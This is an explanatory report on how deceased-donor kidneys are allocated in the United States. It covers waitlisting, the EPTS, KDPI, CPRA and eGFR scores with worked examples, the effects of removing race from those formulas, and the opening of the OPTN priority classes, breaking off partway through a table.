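# Algorithms and Human Judgment in the Allocation of Deceased-Donor Kidneys

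## How a donated kidney reaches a patient

Kidney allocation determines which patient receives a kidney from a donor who has died. In the United States, a computer produces a ranked list of patients for each donated kidney, coordinators offer the kidney in that order, and doctors at each patient's hospital accept or decline it. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the ranking rules under the oversight of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). People make most of the decisions before and after the ranking, including which patients join the list and whether a particular kidney is good enough for the patient at the top of it.

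### Kidney failure and the meaning of urgency

Healthy kidneys filter waste and excess water out of the blood. When they fail, the patient will die, often within weeks, without dialysis or a transplant. Dialysis does part of the kidneys' work, either by passing the blood through an external filter several times a week or by using the lining of the abdomen as the filter. A transplant replaces the failed organ. According to the American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure* (2026), 830,910 Americans are living with kidney failure, including 557,869 on dialysis and 273,041 with a transplant. Their care costs taxpayers $52 billion a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026).

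For patients fit enough for surgery, a transplant is a better treatment than dialysis. *Factors associated with transplant workup completion in a regional kidney program*, a cohort study from Ontario, cites earlier research that links transplantation to longer survival, better quality of life and lower cost. Part of the survival gap exists because hospitals choose fitter patients for surgery. The same research found that the longer a patient spends on dialysis before a transplant, the worse both the patient and the transplanted kidney do. Doctors therefore recommend a transplant before dialysis begins, but most referrals come too late for that. At the Cleveland Clinic program in Florida, about 60 percent of the patients evaluated are already on dialysis.

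Dialysis also changes what it means to call a patient urgent. Federal regulation tells the OPTN to rank candidates (patients registered on the waiting list) from "most to least medically urgent", while allowing for life-sustaining technology that offers an alternative. The National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022) describes how the ranking differs by organ. Livers are allocated by candidates' likelihood of dying on the list, hearts by the treatments and devices candidates need, which are used to indicate urgency, and kidneys mainly by waiting time. A liver candidate who misses an organ may die before another offer, whereas a kidney candidate can usually continue dialysis. The harm of waiting for a kidney builds up over years, and doctors have no single measurement that shows who needs one most.

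Waiting for a kidney is still dangerous. Lentine, Smith and colleagues report in the system's official statistical account, *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, that adult candidates died at a rate of 4.7 per 100 patient-years in 2024, or roughly five deaths for every hundred people who wait a year. The rate ranged from 2.5 to 7.0 across the regions of the country.

### The size of the shortage

On April 3, 2026, 97,059 Americans were waiting for a kidney, according to the American Kidney Fund. Lentine and colleagues report 143,982 adult candidates for 2024, but that number includes everyone who was on the list at any point in the year and counts a patient twice if two hospitals have registered them. About 42 percent of these candidates were temporarily inactive at the end of the year or when they left the list, perhaps because of an infection or an unfinished test. Inactive candidates cannot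 receive offers.

Surgeons performed 21,052 kidney transplants from deceased donors in 2025 and 6,521 from living donors, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS, 2026), a nonprofit contractor to the OPTN. The total was 102 lower than the year before. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) cites an analysis by the Kidney Transplant Collaborative, an advocacy group, showing that the number of deceased kidney donors fell from 15,937 to 15,274. This was the first such decline in more than a decade. It followed reports that recovery teams had begun to remove organs from donors who still showed signs of life, after which thousands of people took their names off donor registries. The timing suggests a connection, though UNOS's interim chief executive said only that the decrease "needs to be better understood".

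In 2024, 3,743 adult candidates came off the waiting list because they had died, and another 4,901 because their doctors judged them too sick for surgery. Counting only the deaths therefore understates the harm of waiting. Lentine and colleagues also followed everyone who joined the list between 2019 and 2021. Three years after joining, 32.4 percent had received a kidney from a deceased donor and 12.9 percent had received one from a living donor. Another 28.2 percent were still waiting, 6.7 percent had died, and 19.8 percent had come off the list for other reasons.

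Many kidneys recovered for transplant are never implanted, which is called non-use (discard in older texts). The non-use rate rose from 18.2 percent in 2013 to 29.3 percent in 2024. *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Israni, Zaun and colleagues, gives counts for left kidneys, right kidneys and joined pairs that come to about 9,300 unused kidneys in 2024. Surgeons seldom remove a heart without a recipient in view, so the non-use rate for hearts, 1.9 percent, is a misleading comparison. In 2024 they left 9,893 hearts in place among 16,989 donors. They recovered an average of 1.87 kidneys per donor, so doubts about a kidney tend to arise only after it has been removed.

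Among kidneys from donors aged 65 or older, 68.9 percent went unused, and some of those were surely too damaged to be worth transplanting. *The Reality of Kidney Nonuse* (2025), from AOPO, the association that represents the regional recovery organizations, lists organ quality among the causes, along with transport problems, hospital staff shortages and the matching system itself. Axios reported that the number of unused kidneys fell in 2025.

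### From referral to the list

A doctor, usually a kidney specialist, first refers the patient to a transplant program, the hospital team that lists candidates and accepts or declines kidneys for them. The program then evaluates the patient. NYU Langone Health's *Reducing Barriers in the Evaluation Process May Improve Access to Lifesaving Procedures* describes blood work, chest imaging and cancer screening, often over several visits and several months, for people who may also have dialysis every week. Afterward, the program decides whether to put the patient on the waiting list. Programs apply different criteria, so a patient whom one rejects may get a transplant at another.

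Most patients referred for a kidney transplant do not reach the waiting list. In *Evaluating Barriers to Kidney Transplantation in the United States*, published in June 2026, Donnelly, Patel and colleagues traced 720,348 adults referred between 2014 and 2025. Of these, 48 percent began an evaluation, 19 percent reached the waiting list, and 10 percent received a transplant. (The journal abstract gives 48 percent as the share who began an evaluation, but NYU's press release gives it as the share who never did.) Among patients who reached each stage, the median time was two months from referral to the start of evaluation and four months from there to the waiting list.

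Where programs had recorded why a patient never reached evaluation, the most common reason that Donnelly and colleagues report was that the patient did not meet the criteria, at 18 percent. In 13 percent of cases the patient had decided against it, and in 12 percent the program could not make contact. Financial or insurance trouble accounted for 7 percent and death for 4 percent. Patients with severe obesity were 30 percent less likely to begin an evaluation. The difference was only 6 percent for people who had never married and 2 percent for rural patients, and the latter was barely distinguishable from no difference, though NYU's announcement gives all three factors equal prominence.

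The data come from electronic records that cover a little more than a third of US transplant centers. Patients who moved to a hospital outside the dataset could look like dropouts, and those referred in 2025 had little time to get on a list. The true share who eventually do is therefore probably somewhat above 19 percent. Even after a generous correction, most referred patients would never be ranked. A perfectly fair ranking would not help them, because the computer ranks only patients whom transplant programs have already listed.

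If a patient is already on dialysis when listed, OPTN policy counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if that was years earlier. A late referral therefore doesn't reduce the patient's waiting time in the ranking, but the patient misses the chance to be offered kidneys that became available before listing.

### From donor to match run

Organ procurement organizations (OPOs) recover organs from deceased donors. Each OPO is a nonprofit with a federal contract and a monopoly in one region of the country, and every hospital there must work with it. When a patient in intensive care is dying or has died, the hospital notifies the OPO. OPO staff establish whether the patient had registered as a donor or ask the family for permission, then collect the facts that transplant hospitals will want: age and medical history, blood and tissue type, infections, and laboratory measures of kidney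 function.

How the donor died also matters. After brain death, a ventilator keeps oxygen flowing to the organs until surgeons remove them. After circulatory death, the heart has stopped, so the kidneys spend some minutes warm and without oxygen. Circulatory-death donors made up 43.8 percent of deceased kidney donors in 2024, and programs left 36.4 percent of these donors' kidneys unused. The kidneys that surgeons did transplant lasted nearly as long as those from brain-death donors, with 75.2 percent still working after five years, compared with 77.0 percent. These figures cover only kidneys that surgeons had inspected and accepted, so they do not show how well the refused kidneys would have worked.

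The OPO enters the donor's data into the national computer system, which generates a match run, a ranked list of candidates for that donor's kidney. The software first removes candidates who could not use the kidney, for instance because of blood type, and then ranks the rest. The inputs include three percentage scores: EPTS for a candidate's expected survival after transplant, KDPI for how long the kidney is expected to work, and CPRA for the share of donors whose kidneys a candidate's immune system would probably reject. Income, fame and insurance status do not affect the ranking.

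A match run depends on the accuracy of the records it uses. The National Academies cite research by Husain and colleagues, who found that from 2008 to 2015, between 14 and 20 percent of the kidneys eventually transplanted had first been offered to at least one candidate who was already dead. Part of the background was a 2011 change that removed many state death records from the federal file the OPTN used. But dialysis units and transplant centers report deaths to another federal database almost immediately, and the National Academies found it "perplexing" that nobody used that source to keep the list current.

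### Offers, transport and surgery

Once the OPO has the match run, it starts to offer the kidney. A surgeon or kidney specialist at the candidate's program reviews the donor's data and must answer quickly; if the program declines, the offer passes to the next candidate's program, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). The patient often never learns that a kidney was offered. Programs differ widely in what they will accept, and OPO coordinators sometimes depart from the ranked order to place a kidney while it is still usable.

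Delay matters because an organ deteriorates without a blood supply, as its cells receive no oxygen and run short of energy. Chilling a kidney slows the damage but doesn't stop it, and the return of warm blood during the transplant causes further injury. Doctors call the time an organ spends chilled "cold ischemia time". The National Academies give the maximum as 24 to 36 hours for a kidney, 8 to 12 for a liver and 4 to 6 for a heart. A kidney can therefore travel farther than a heart and be refused more times before it is transplanted, but each refusal adds hours of delay, which may make an acceptable kidney doubtful.

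Such injury can cause delayed graft function, in which a new kidney works so poorly at first that the patient needs dialysis within a week of the operation. This happened to 26.7 percent of adult recipients in 2024. Lentine and colleagues associate policies that share kidneys over a wider area with longer cold times and more delayed graft function, so a rule that gives distant patients a fairer chance may also give some of them a more damaged kidney.

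Once a program accepts, the OPO arranges transport by road or air and the program calls the patient in. The team checks that the patient is well enough for surgery that day and has no antibodies against the donor's tissue. The surgeon examines the kidney and can still refuse it. If the transplant goes ahead, the surgeon places the kidney in the lower abdomen, joins its artery and vein to the patient's own and connects it to the bladder, usually leaving the failed kidneys in place. The patient then takes drugs to suppress the immune system for as long as the kidney lasts. Among people who received a deceased donor's kidney between 2017 and 2019, the kidney was still working after five years in 82.5 percent of those aged 18 to 34 and 66.1 percent of those 65 or older, a figure that counts death with a working kidney as a loss. Some recipients need another transplant, and about one in ten candidates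 on the 2024 list had already had one.

### Four kinds of computation

In this field, "algorithm" can mean a fixed rule, a statistical score, a machine-learning model or a large language model. The US ranks patients by a fixed rule that a committee wrote, which uses statistical scores as inputs. Neither a machine-learning model nor a large language model sets the order.

A fixed rule is a set of instructions that people decide in advance. For example, it might put candidates who meet a certain condition ahead of those who do not, and rank those who are otherwise equal by how long they have waited. The same facts always give the same order, which anyone with the policy and the data could work out by hand. The priorities change only when the people in charge amend the policy.

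Statistical scores are partly predictions. Analysts choose which outcome to predict, such as death or failure of the transplanted kidney, and which facts to use, such as age and years on dialysis. They then estimate from past patients' records how strongly each fact was associated with that outcome, and build a formula that turns a new patient's facts into a number. The formula describes groups much better than individuals, and many people with a poor score outlive people with a good one.

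Machine-learning predictions, like statistical scores, come from past records, but the software searches many variables and their combinations for the pattern that best predicts an outcome, such as whether every hospital will refuse a given kidney. The two categories overlap, since some methods appear in textbooks on both. The important difference for a patient is whether an outsider can recompute the number and see which variables drove it. This is easy with a short published formula but may be nearly impossible with a model of several hundred variables, even for the people who built it.

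A large language model is software trained on a very large amount of text to produce new text. It can summarize a donor's medical notes. Given descriptions of two patients and asked which should receive the kidney, it will produce a fluent answer with reasons, but the answer may change if the question is reworded or asked again.

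## The measurements and predictions that feed the ranking

The ranking rule uses numbers that people and other formulas have already produced, and an error in one of them can move a candidate up or down just as a change in the rule can. Four of these numbers matter most. eGFR can start a candidate's waiting time. EPTS and KDPI are used together to match the kidneys expected to last longest with the candidates expected to live longest. CPRA gives extra priority to candidates who are hard to match. eGFR and CPRA estimate a patient's present condition, while EPTS and KDPI are forecasts and are less reliable than their precise percentages suggest.

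### eGFR: when the clock starts

Kidneys clear the blood of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. When they filter more slowly, creatinine builds up, so an ordinary blood test indirectly measures kidney function. Measuring filtration directly takes hours, because someone must inject a marker substance and track how fast the body clears it. Doctors usually estimate it from the creatinine level with an equation instead. The result, called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), is in milliliters per minute, adjusted to a standard body size. A healthy young adult has an eGFR of around 100.

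In 2021 two US kidney organizations recommended an equation whose only inputs are creatinine, age and sex, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, it is:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 therefore has an eGFR of 19.7. (For a woman with creatinine above 0.7, 0.7 replaces 0.9 and the result goes up by 1.2 percent.)

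According to a sample patient letter from the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2023), waiting time for a kidney transplant runs from the start of regular dialysis or from the first eGFR of 20 or below on or after registration, whichever is earlier. Since kidneys are allocated mainly by waiting time, a patient who reaches the eGFR threshold a year late loses a year of priority.

The eGFR cutoff is more precise than the estimates it is applied to. Creatinine depends on muscle as well as on the kidneys, so two people with the same true kidney function can have different eGFRs. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that the common estimates corresponded poorly with directly measured function.

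### EPTS: how long the candidate may live

Analysts at the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), the contractor that analyzes national transplant data, built the EPTS score for the OPTN's kidney committee. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method that estimates how much each characteristic multiplies a person's risk of dying at any given time. The committee asked for only four characteristics, to keep the score simple and transparent: age, diabetes, any previous organ transplant, and years on dialysis. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) gives the current formula. With the diabetes terms grouped together, it reads:

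Raw EPTS = 0.047 × A + 0.398 × T + 0.315 × ln(Y + 1) + 0.130 × N + D × [1.262 − 0.015 × A − 0.237 × T − 0.099 × ln(Y + 1) − 0.348 × N]

A is the candidate's age minus 25, or zero if the candidate is younger than 25. T is 1 if the candidate has had a previous transplant, N is 1 if the candidate is not on dialysis, and D is 1 if the candidate has diabetes; each is otherwise zero. Y is the number of years on dialysis, and ln is the natural logarithm.

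Ruth and Martin are hypothetical candidates who have each spent three years on dialysis and have had no previous transplant. Ruth is 45 and does not have diabetes, while Martin is 55 and does.

| Term | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.047 × 20 = 0.94 | 0.047 × 30 = 1.41 |
| Dialysis | 0.315 × ln 4 = 0.44 | 0.315 × ln 4 = 0.44 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1.26 |
| Diabetes and age | 0 | −0.015 × 30 = −0.45 |
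| Diabetes and dialysis | 0 | −0.099 × ln 4 = −0.14 |
| Raw EPTS | 1.38 | 2.52 |
| EPTS score | 17% | 71% |

The last row comes from OPTN's *EPTS Mapping Table* (2025), which compares each raw value with those of all adults on the waiting list on December 31, 2024. Ruth's 17 percent means that about 17 percent of those people had a better outlook than she does. The raw values are on a logarithmic scale, so the difference of 1.14 between them means that Martin's estimated risk of death at any given time after a transplant is e^1.14, or about three, times Ruth's.

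The ranking uses EPTS only for kidneys with a KDPI of 20 percent or below, for which candidates who score 20 percent or below get priority. Martin does not qualify for this priority. Ruth does, but developing diabetes would raise her score from 17 to 50 percent. Age alone does not determine the score. In OPTN's examples, a 52-year-old who has not started dialysis scores 18 percent, while a 22-year-old with diabetes, two earlier transplants and almost seven years of dialysis scores 32 percent.

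Waiting also changes the score. The computer recalculates it every night, adding a day of age and, for those on dialysis, a day of treatment. On the 2025 table, the cutoff for priority for the best kidneys is a raw value of 1.52. Ruth would pass it after about 15 more months and lose that priority, even though she would have more waiting time.

The c-statistic is the usual measure of how well a formula like EPTS predicts survival. Among pairs of recipients in which one died before the other, it is the share in which the formula had assigned the higher risk to the person who died first. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect formula 1.0. EPTS scores 0.69, so it puts about 31 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. A model with every available predictor reached only about 0.72, so the committee gave up little accuracy by choosing a simpler formula, and the records do not allow a much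 better prediction of how long a particular person will live.

OPTN acknowledges that the score separates people at opposite ends of the scale much better than it separates similar people, and gives this as a reason to sort candidates into two groups instead of ranking them one by one. But any cutoff has similar people on either side, and a candidate at 20 percent is practically indistinguishable from one at 21. The formula also omits heart disease, frailty and smoking, and it treats mild, well-controlled diabetes the same as severe diabetes. If a program has not verified a candidate's four facts, the computer places that candidate outside the top 20 percent, so a healthy patient can lose access to the best kidneys because of a clerical lapse.

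### KDPI: how long the kidney may last

KDPI scores the donor roughly as EPTS scores the candidate. It is calculated from a sum with one term for each of eight factors: the donor's age, height, weight, history of hypertension, history of diabetes, cause of death, creatinine level, and whether donation followed circulatory death. The table compares the coefficients in force since October 31, 2024, with the earlier ones, as Poff (2024) presented them to the OPTN's board in *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus*.

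| Donor characteristic | Earlier coefficient | Current coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Age, per year above or below 40 | 0.0128 | 0.0092 |
| Under 18, additional, × (age − 18) | −0.0194 | 0.0113 |
| Over 50, additional, × (age − 50) | 0.0107 | 0.0067 |
| Height, per 10 cm above 170 cm | −0.0464 | −0.0557 |
| Weight under 80 kg, × (weight − 80) ÷ 5 | −0.0199 | −0.0333 |
| Hypertension | 0.1260 | 0.1106 |
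| Diabetes | 0.1300 | 0.2577 |
| Death from stroke | 0.0881 | 0.0743 |
| Creatinine, per mg/dL above or below 1 | 0.2200 | 0.2128 |
| Creatinine over 1.5, additional, per mg/dL | −0.2090 | −0.2199 |
| Donation after circulatory death | 0.1330 | 0.1966 |
| Black or African American donor | 0.1790 | removed |
| Positive for hepatitis C | 0.2400 | removed |

Raising e to the power of the sum gives the Kidney Donor Risk Index (KDRI), the estimated risk that the transplant will fail relative to the risk for a kidney from a reference donor. Dividing the KDRI by the median for the previous year's donors gives a ratio of 1.0 for a donor at the median. A table converts this ratio to a percentage, the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI). A KDPI of 80 percent means a higher estimated risk than for 80 percent of the donors whose kidneys surgeons recovered the year before.

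OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI)* (2024) calculates the index for a 52-year-old donor with hypertension who died of a stroke. The donor was 183 cm tall, weighed 81 kg, had a creatinine of 1.7, and donated after circulatory death. The terms add up to about 0.54, which makes the KDRI about 1.7, or 1.28 times the median. The guide gives a KDPI of 46 percent, which must be a mistake because a donor with above-median risk cannot rank below 50. The guide's survival table places a ratio of 1.28 between 70 and 80 percent.

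KDPI determines which set of ranking rules applies to a kidney, and surgeons use it when they judge an offer. A program needs a candidate's written consent before it can accept a kidney with a KDPI above 85 percent for that candidate. OPTN estimates that, among single kidneys transplanted from 2012 to 2022, 80 percent of those with a KDPI of 20 were still working after five years, compared with 61 percent at a KDPI of 90 and 43 percent at 99. These estimates do not adjust for differences between recipients, so some of the gap probably reflects who received which kidneys.

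The c-statistic of KDPI is about 0.60, roughly midway between chance and the c-statistic of EPTS. Adding tissue matching, cold time and the type of operation to the earlier version raised the c-statistic only from 0.596 to 0.601. Some of the weakness is unavoidable, since a kidney's survival also depends on the recipient and the hospital that cares for them. But KDPI also omits facts about the kidney itself, such as biopsy results, visible damage and infections, and a donor's two kidneys get the same number even if one is injured. HealthDay (2026) reports a study by Thiessen Philbrook and colleagues in which combining KDPI with markers in the donor's urine better predicted how both of a donor's kidneys would do.

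A model's accuracy depends on both discrimination, which the c-statistic measures, and calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 40 percent of kidneys with a predicted 40 percent chance of failure do fail. Miller, Poff and colleagues (2025), in *Updating the kidney donor risk index*, found that calibration was weak at both ends of the scale and that the model tended to overstate the risk of the worst-rated donors. They also cite evidence of a "labelling effect", in which a high KDPI itself makes programs less willing to take a kidney, though one of the papers they cite questions it. If the effect is real, usable kidneys may be going to waste because the model exaggerates risk at the top of the scale.

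### CPRA: how many donors a candidate can accept

Pregnancy, blood transfusions and earlier transplants can leave a person with antibodies against other people's tissue. These antibodies target proteins called human leukocyte antigens (HLA), which vary from person to person. If a donor has an antigen that a candidate's antibodies attack, the transplanted kidney may fail quickly.

A laboratory tests the candidate's blood for these antibodies, and the transplant program enters a list of "unacceptable" antigens. Software compares the list with the tissue types of a large reference population to calculate the CPRA, the percentage of donors who would have at least one of those antigens. The CPRA does not predict how a candidate will fare after surgery, so a c-statistic would mean little here.

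A candidate with a CPRA of 50 is incompatible with half of all donors. At 98, only one donor in 50 is compatible, and a candidate would need about 34 donors for an even chance of a compatible one, ignoring blood type and distance. At 99.9, the number is nearly 700. Small differences near the top of the scale therefore matter a great deal, and the extra priority rises steeply there.

CPRA depends partly on clinical judgment, though it looks like the most mechanical of the four numbers. Antibodies vary in strength, and the transplant program decides how strong one must be before it lists the corresponding antigen as unacceptable. A cautious program gives its candidate a higher CPRA and more priority, but also screens out donors whom a less cautious program would accept. Two hospitals can therefore give the same patient different scores without either making an error.

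### How race entered the eGFR equation

In 1999 the developers of a widely used eGFR equation added an adjustment for Black patients. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the adjustment rested on some studies with few Black participants, who had higher creatinine on average, and on a false theory that greater muscle mass explained the difference. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports that the adjustment multiplied Black patients' results by 1.210 in the equation known as MDRD and by 1.159 in its successor, CKD-EPI. Laboratories commonly printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else.

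Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine, and CKD-EPI gives both an eGFR of 18 before any adjustment for race. The patient who is not Black is below 20 and starts to accumulate waiting time. For the Black patient, the laboratory multiplies 18 by 1.159 and reports 20.9, so waiting time does not start until the unadjusted eGFR falls to 20 ÷ 1.159, or 17.3. If kidney function is falling by 2 points a year, the Black patient reaches a reported eGFR of 20 about 16 months after a patient of another race with identical blood tests. With the MDRD multiplier, the delay is about 21 months.

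The delay affected patients who had not yet started dialysis, since waiting time begins with dialysis whatever the eGFR. A higher eGFR could also postpone referral to a specialist and the chance of a transplant before dialysis. In the cohort that Zelnick and colleagues studied, dropping the multiplier was associated with reaching an eGFR below 20 sooner.

### Giving back lost waiting time

The OPTN banned race-inclusive formulas on July 27, 2022 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). Transplant programs may choose their own equation, but under the policy it ["must not use a race-based variable"](). The ban did not help Black patients already on the list with a late start date. In December 2022 the OPTN's board voted unanimously to correct those dates, and the order took effect on January 5, 2023 (UNOS, *Waiting time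 adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*).

Programs had to review every Black candidate on their lists. To restore waiting time, they needed documents showing that on some past date the candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race term but 20 or below without it. The blood test was often years old and from another health system. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes one hospital with 274 eligible Black patients, of whom 109 received extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. Another 104 received none because their laboratory records were missing.

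In the first year, 32 percent of Black candidates' listings nationally received a correction, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. Some of the other candidates had no lost time to recover, for example because doctors found their kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis. But Rohan Khazanchi, who led the main national study of the policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some programs may also have had more staff than others to search old records. If so, the correction a patient received depended partly on where they were listed.

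Khazanchi and colleagues published that study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. It covered 181,314 adult candidates, 56,344 of them Black, from January 2022 to June 2025. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a policy and then tests for a sudden jump and a change of slope afterward. According to HCPLive, 21,119 candidates gained a median of 1.7 years, and the transplant rate among Black candidates jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95 percent confidence interval, 3.5 to 7.0). By the end of the study, 7,484 of the credited candidates had received a kidney.

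The design cannot rule out other causes. It used only a year of data from before the policy, and the ban on race-inclusive equations came in the middle of that year. Programs also submitted their corrections over many months, whereas the model assumes one sudden jump. Still, the rate rose in the group that the policy targeted and not in the comparison group, which a general increase in transplants would not explain.

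The change in other candidates' transplant rate was not statistically significant. HCPLive gives it as 0.6 per 1,000 listings, with an interval of −1.8 to 0.7, but the figure is probably missing a minus sign, since the middle of that interval is about −0.6. L. Ebony Boulware, a physician at Wake Forest University who wrote a commentary on the study, concluded that the findings "suggest that improving transplant care for Black individuals did not harm" others.

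That slightly overstates the result. With a fixed supply of kidneys, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have meant a loss of roughly 2.4 per 1,000 for all other candidates, who are a larger group. The interval excludes a loss that large, so the gain did not come entirely from other candidates, but part of it may have. Such a loss would not show that the correction was unfair, because those candidates had been ahead partly as a result of the faulty equation.

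After the jump, the rate among Black candidates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month, which over the 30 months to June 2025 would cancel about 3 of the 5.3 gained. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that the policy had repaid a historical debt and that the remaining obstacle was getting onto the list. His account makes sense, since a one-time credit most helps the people it lifts near the top, and its effect must shrink once they have their transplants. However, the study did not test this explanation, and the rate among other candidates fell at the same pace. The decline therefore seems to have affected everyone, and these figures show no sign that the gap between the groups widened again.

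The correction continues for new patients. In June 2025, OPTN (2025) proposed rules confirming that programs must assess every registered kidney candidate for lost time. The rules also gave programs until September 11, 2026, to send the new notices to candidates registered since January 2024.

### Taking race out of the donor score

KDPI used race differently, taking the donor's race as a predictor of how long the kidney would last. The researchers who published the index in 2009 found that kidneys from Black donors failed at about 1.2 times the rate of other kidneys, after adjusting for the other factors. Including race could add up to 20 percentage points to a donor's KDPI. Poff compares two donors who differ only in race. The Black donor's score is 13 points higher and falls above 85 percent, a range in which about 70 percent of kidneys go unused. Hepatitis C carried a similar penalty,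 which made sense until drugs that cure more than 95 percent of infections arrived in 2014.

The OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee considered three remedies: setting the two coefficients to zero and leaving the rest alone, refitting the whole model without them, or replacing race with a test for variants of the APOL1 gene. The committee chose to refit the model. SRTR re-estimated the coefficients on 50,769 transplants from 2018 to 2021, and the newer data also changed the formula. For example, the weight for donor diabetes nearly doubled, which Miller and colleagues show was due to the newer data and not the removal of race.

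Since KDPI is a percentile, moving some donors down must move others up. Booker (2025), in *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus*, compared the six months before and after the change. The median KDPI of Black donors fell from 69 to 58 percent, while that of white donors rose from 57 to 64 percent. Black donors' share of the best band rose from 6.1 to 17.1 percent. The non-use rate for their kidneys fell from 31.5 to 29.0 percent, but the overall rate barely changed, from 28.9 to 28.7 percent.

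*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) followed the change for a year. The share of Black donors' kidneys that programs used rose from 66.9 to 71.5 percent, while the share for other donors rose from 70.1 to 72.1 percent. Within most KDPI bands, however, the use of Black donors' kidneys fell, and the paper concludes that the gain came mainly from kidneys moving between bands. Use can fall within bands even as more kidneys reach patients, because a kidney that moves to a better band was probably among the best in its old band and may be among the weakest in its new one. Other rules changed during the same year, so the new formula may not explain all of the gain.

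### Should a formula drop a variable that predicts?

Donor race still helped predict graft failure, which was awkward for those who wanted it removed from KDPI. When Miller and colleagues refitted the original model to recent transplants, the hepatitis C coefficient fell from 0.24 to about zero, but the race coefficient fell only from 0.18 to 0.15, which corresponds to a 16 percent higher risk of failure for kidneys from Black donors. On a purely statistical view, a formula that omits race makes these kidneys look slightly safer than they are on average, and their recipients bear the understated risk. Many of those recipients are Black, because tissue matching makes such pairings more likely.

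Supporters of removal reply that an average for a racial group does not describe an individual donor. The most likely biological explanation for the higher failure rate is variants of the APOL1 gene. Poff puts the share of African Americans with the relevant variants at 13 percent, and only about one in five people with two copies develops kidney disease. The race term rated every Black donor's kidneys as worse because of a risk that most of those donors did not carry. It also relied on the race that OPO staff entered on a form.

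Removing the race term also did little harm to the model's performance. The c-statistic stayed at about 0.6, and calibration did not get noticeably worse in any of the groups that Miller and colleagues checked. The stable c-statistic is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 13 percent of the donors were Black, so fewer than a quarter of all pairs include one Black donor and one donor of another race. Those are the pairs that a race term is most likely to reorder, so the overall c-statistic could hardly change much. The calibration results by race are more persuasive, because they would show whether the new formula had become misleading for Black donors.

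About 86 percent of the 347 people and organizations that registered an opinion supported the proposal, and 6 percent opposed it. Some wanted SRTR to rebuild the index from scratch. Others worried about children, who have high priority for kidneys with a KDPI of 34 percent or below. Removing the hepatitis C penalty would bring infected kidneys into that range, and parents generally refuse them. The committee judged the risk small, but in Booker's counts the number of donors without hepatitis C in that range fell from 2,276 to 1,764 between the two half-years, a drop of 22 percent. The range as a whole also shrank, so removing the penalty explains only part of the drop, but the objection was reasonable.

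The case for removing race is stronger for eGFR than for KDPI. An eGFR equation estimates something that doctors can measure directly in the patient, and when the race term was wrong, that patient lost waiting time. The 2021 equation, which omits race, still tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black patients and overestimate it slightly in others, but for a transplant candidate an underestimate only means that waiting time starts sooner. Removing race from KDPI loses a small amount of real information but allows more kidneys from Black donors to be used. That seems worthwhile while the index is this imprecise. A reliable genetic test could make this trade-off unnecessary, and the committee said it would reconsider APOL1 after a national study of the gene, due to finish in late 2025, had reported. In December 2025 OPTN (2025) put a possible update of the KDPI calculation on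 its kidney committee's agenda.

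## How the ranking rules order patients

For each donor, the US computer system removes the candidates who cannot use the kidney and selects one of four priority tables according to the donor's KDPI. It puts each remaining candidate in the highest class for which they qualify, then orders each class by points. Everyone in a higher class ranks ahead of everyone in a lower one, regardless of points, so a person who has waited nine years can rank behind one who has waited three.

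OPTN (2024) sets out the whole rule as Policy 8. OPTN's *Policies* (2025) lists no later change to it, although the OPTN has proposed replacing the classes with a single weighted score.

### Who is screened out

Blood type rules out most candidates. Almost anyone can take a type O kidney, but type O candidates can safely take only type O kidneys. The policy generally reserves these kidneys for them because they would otherwise wait far longer than other candidates. Type A kidneys go to candidates with type A or AB, type B kidneys to type B, and type AB kidneys to type AB. The main exception lets type B candidates accept kidneys from some donors with a weaker form of the A antigen, if the candidate consents in writing and the candidate's program has set a limit on their antibody levels. The computer also removes candidates whose program has listed any of the donor's antigens as unacceptable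 for them.

Some kidneys never reach the candidates who need only a kidney. If the OPO is also placing the donor's heart, lungs, liver or pancreas, it must first offer the kidney under the rules for people who need a kidney and one of those organs. OPTN (2025) describes a proposal to make those rules more consistent. Its multi-organ committee planned to send the proposal to the board that December.

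### Classes

The table for kidneys with a KDPI of 20 or below has 43 classes. The tables for 21 to 34 and for 35 to 85 have 32 each, and the one for kidneys above 85 has 25. Many classes differ only in blood type or distance, so they are easier to read in groups. "Nearby" means the candidate's hospital is within 250 nautical miles of the donor's. A perfect tissue match means the candidate's body would recognize none of the donor's antigens as foreign at three sites, HLA-A, HLA-B and HLA-DR.

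| Candidates | Classes, KDPI 0–20 | Classes, KDPI 35–85 |
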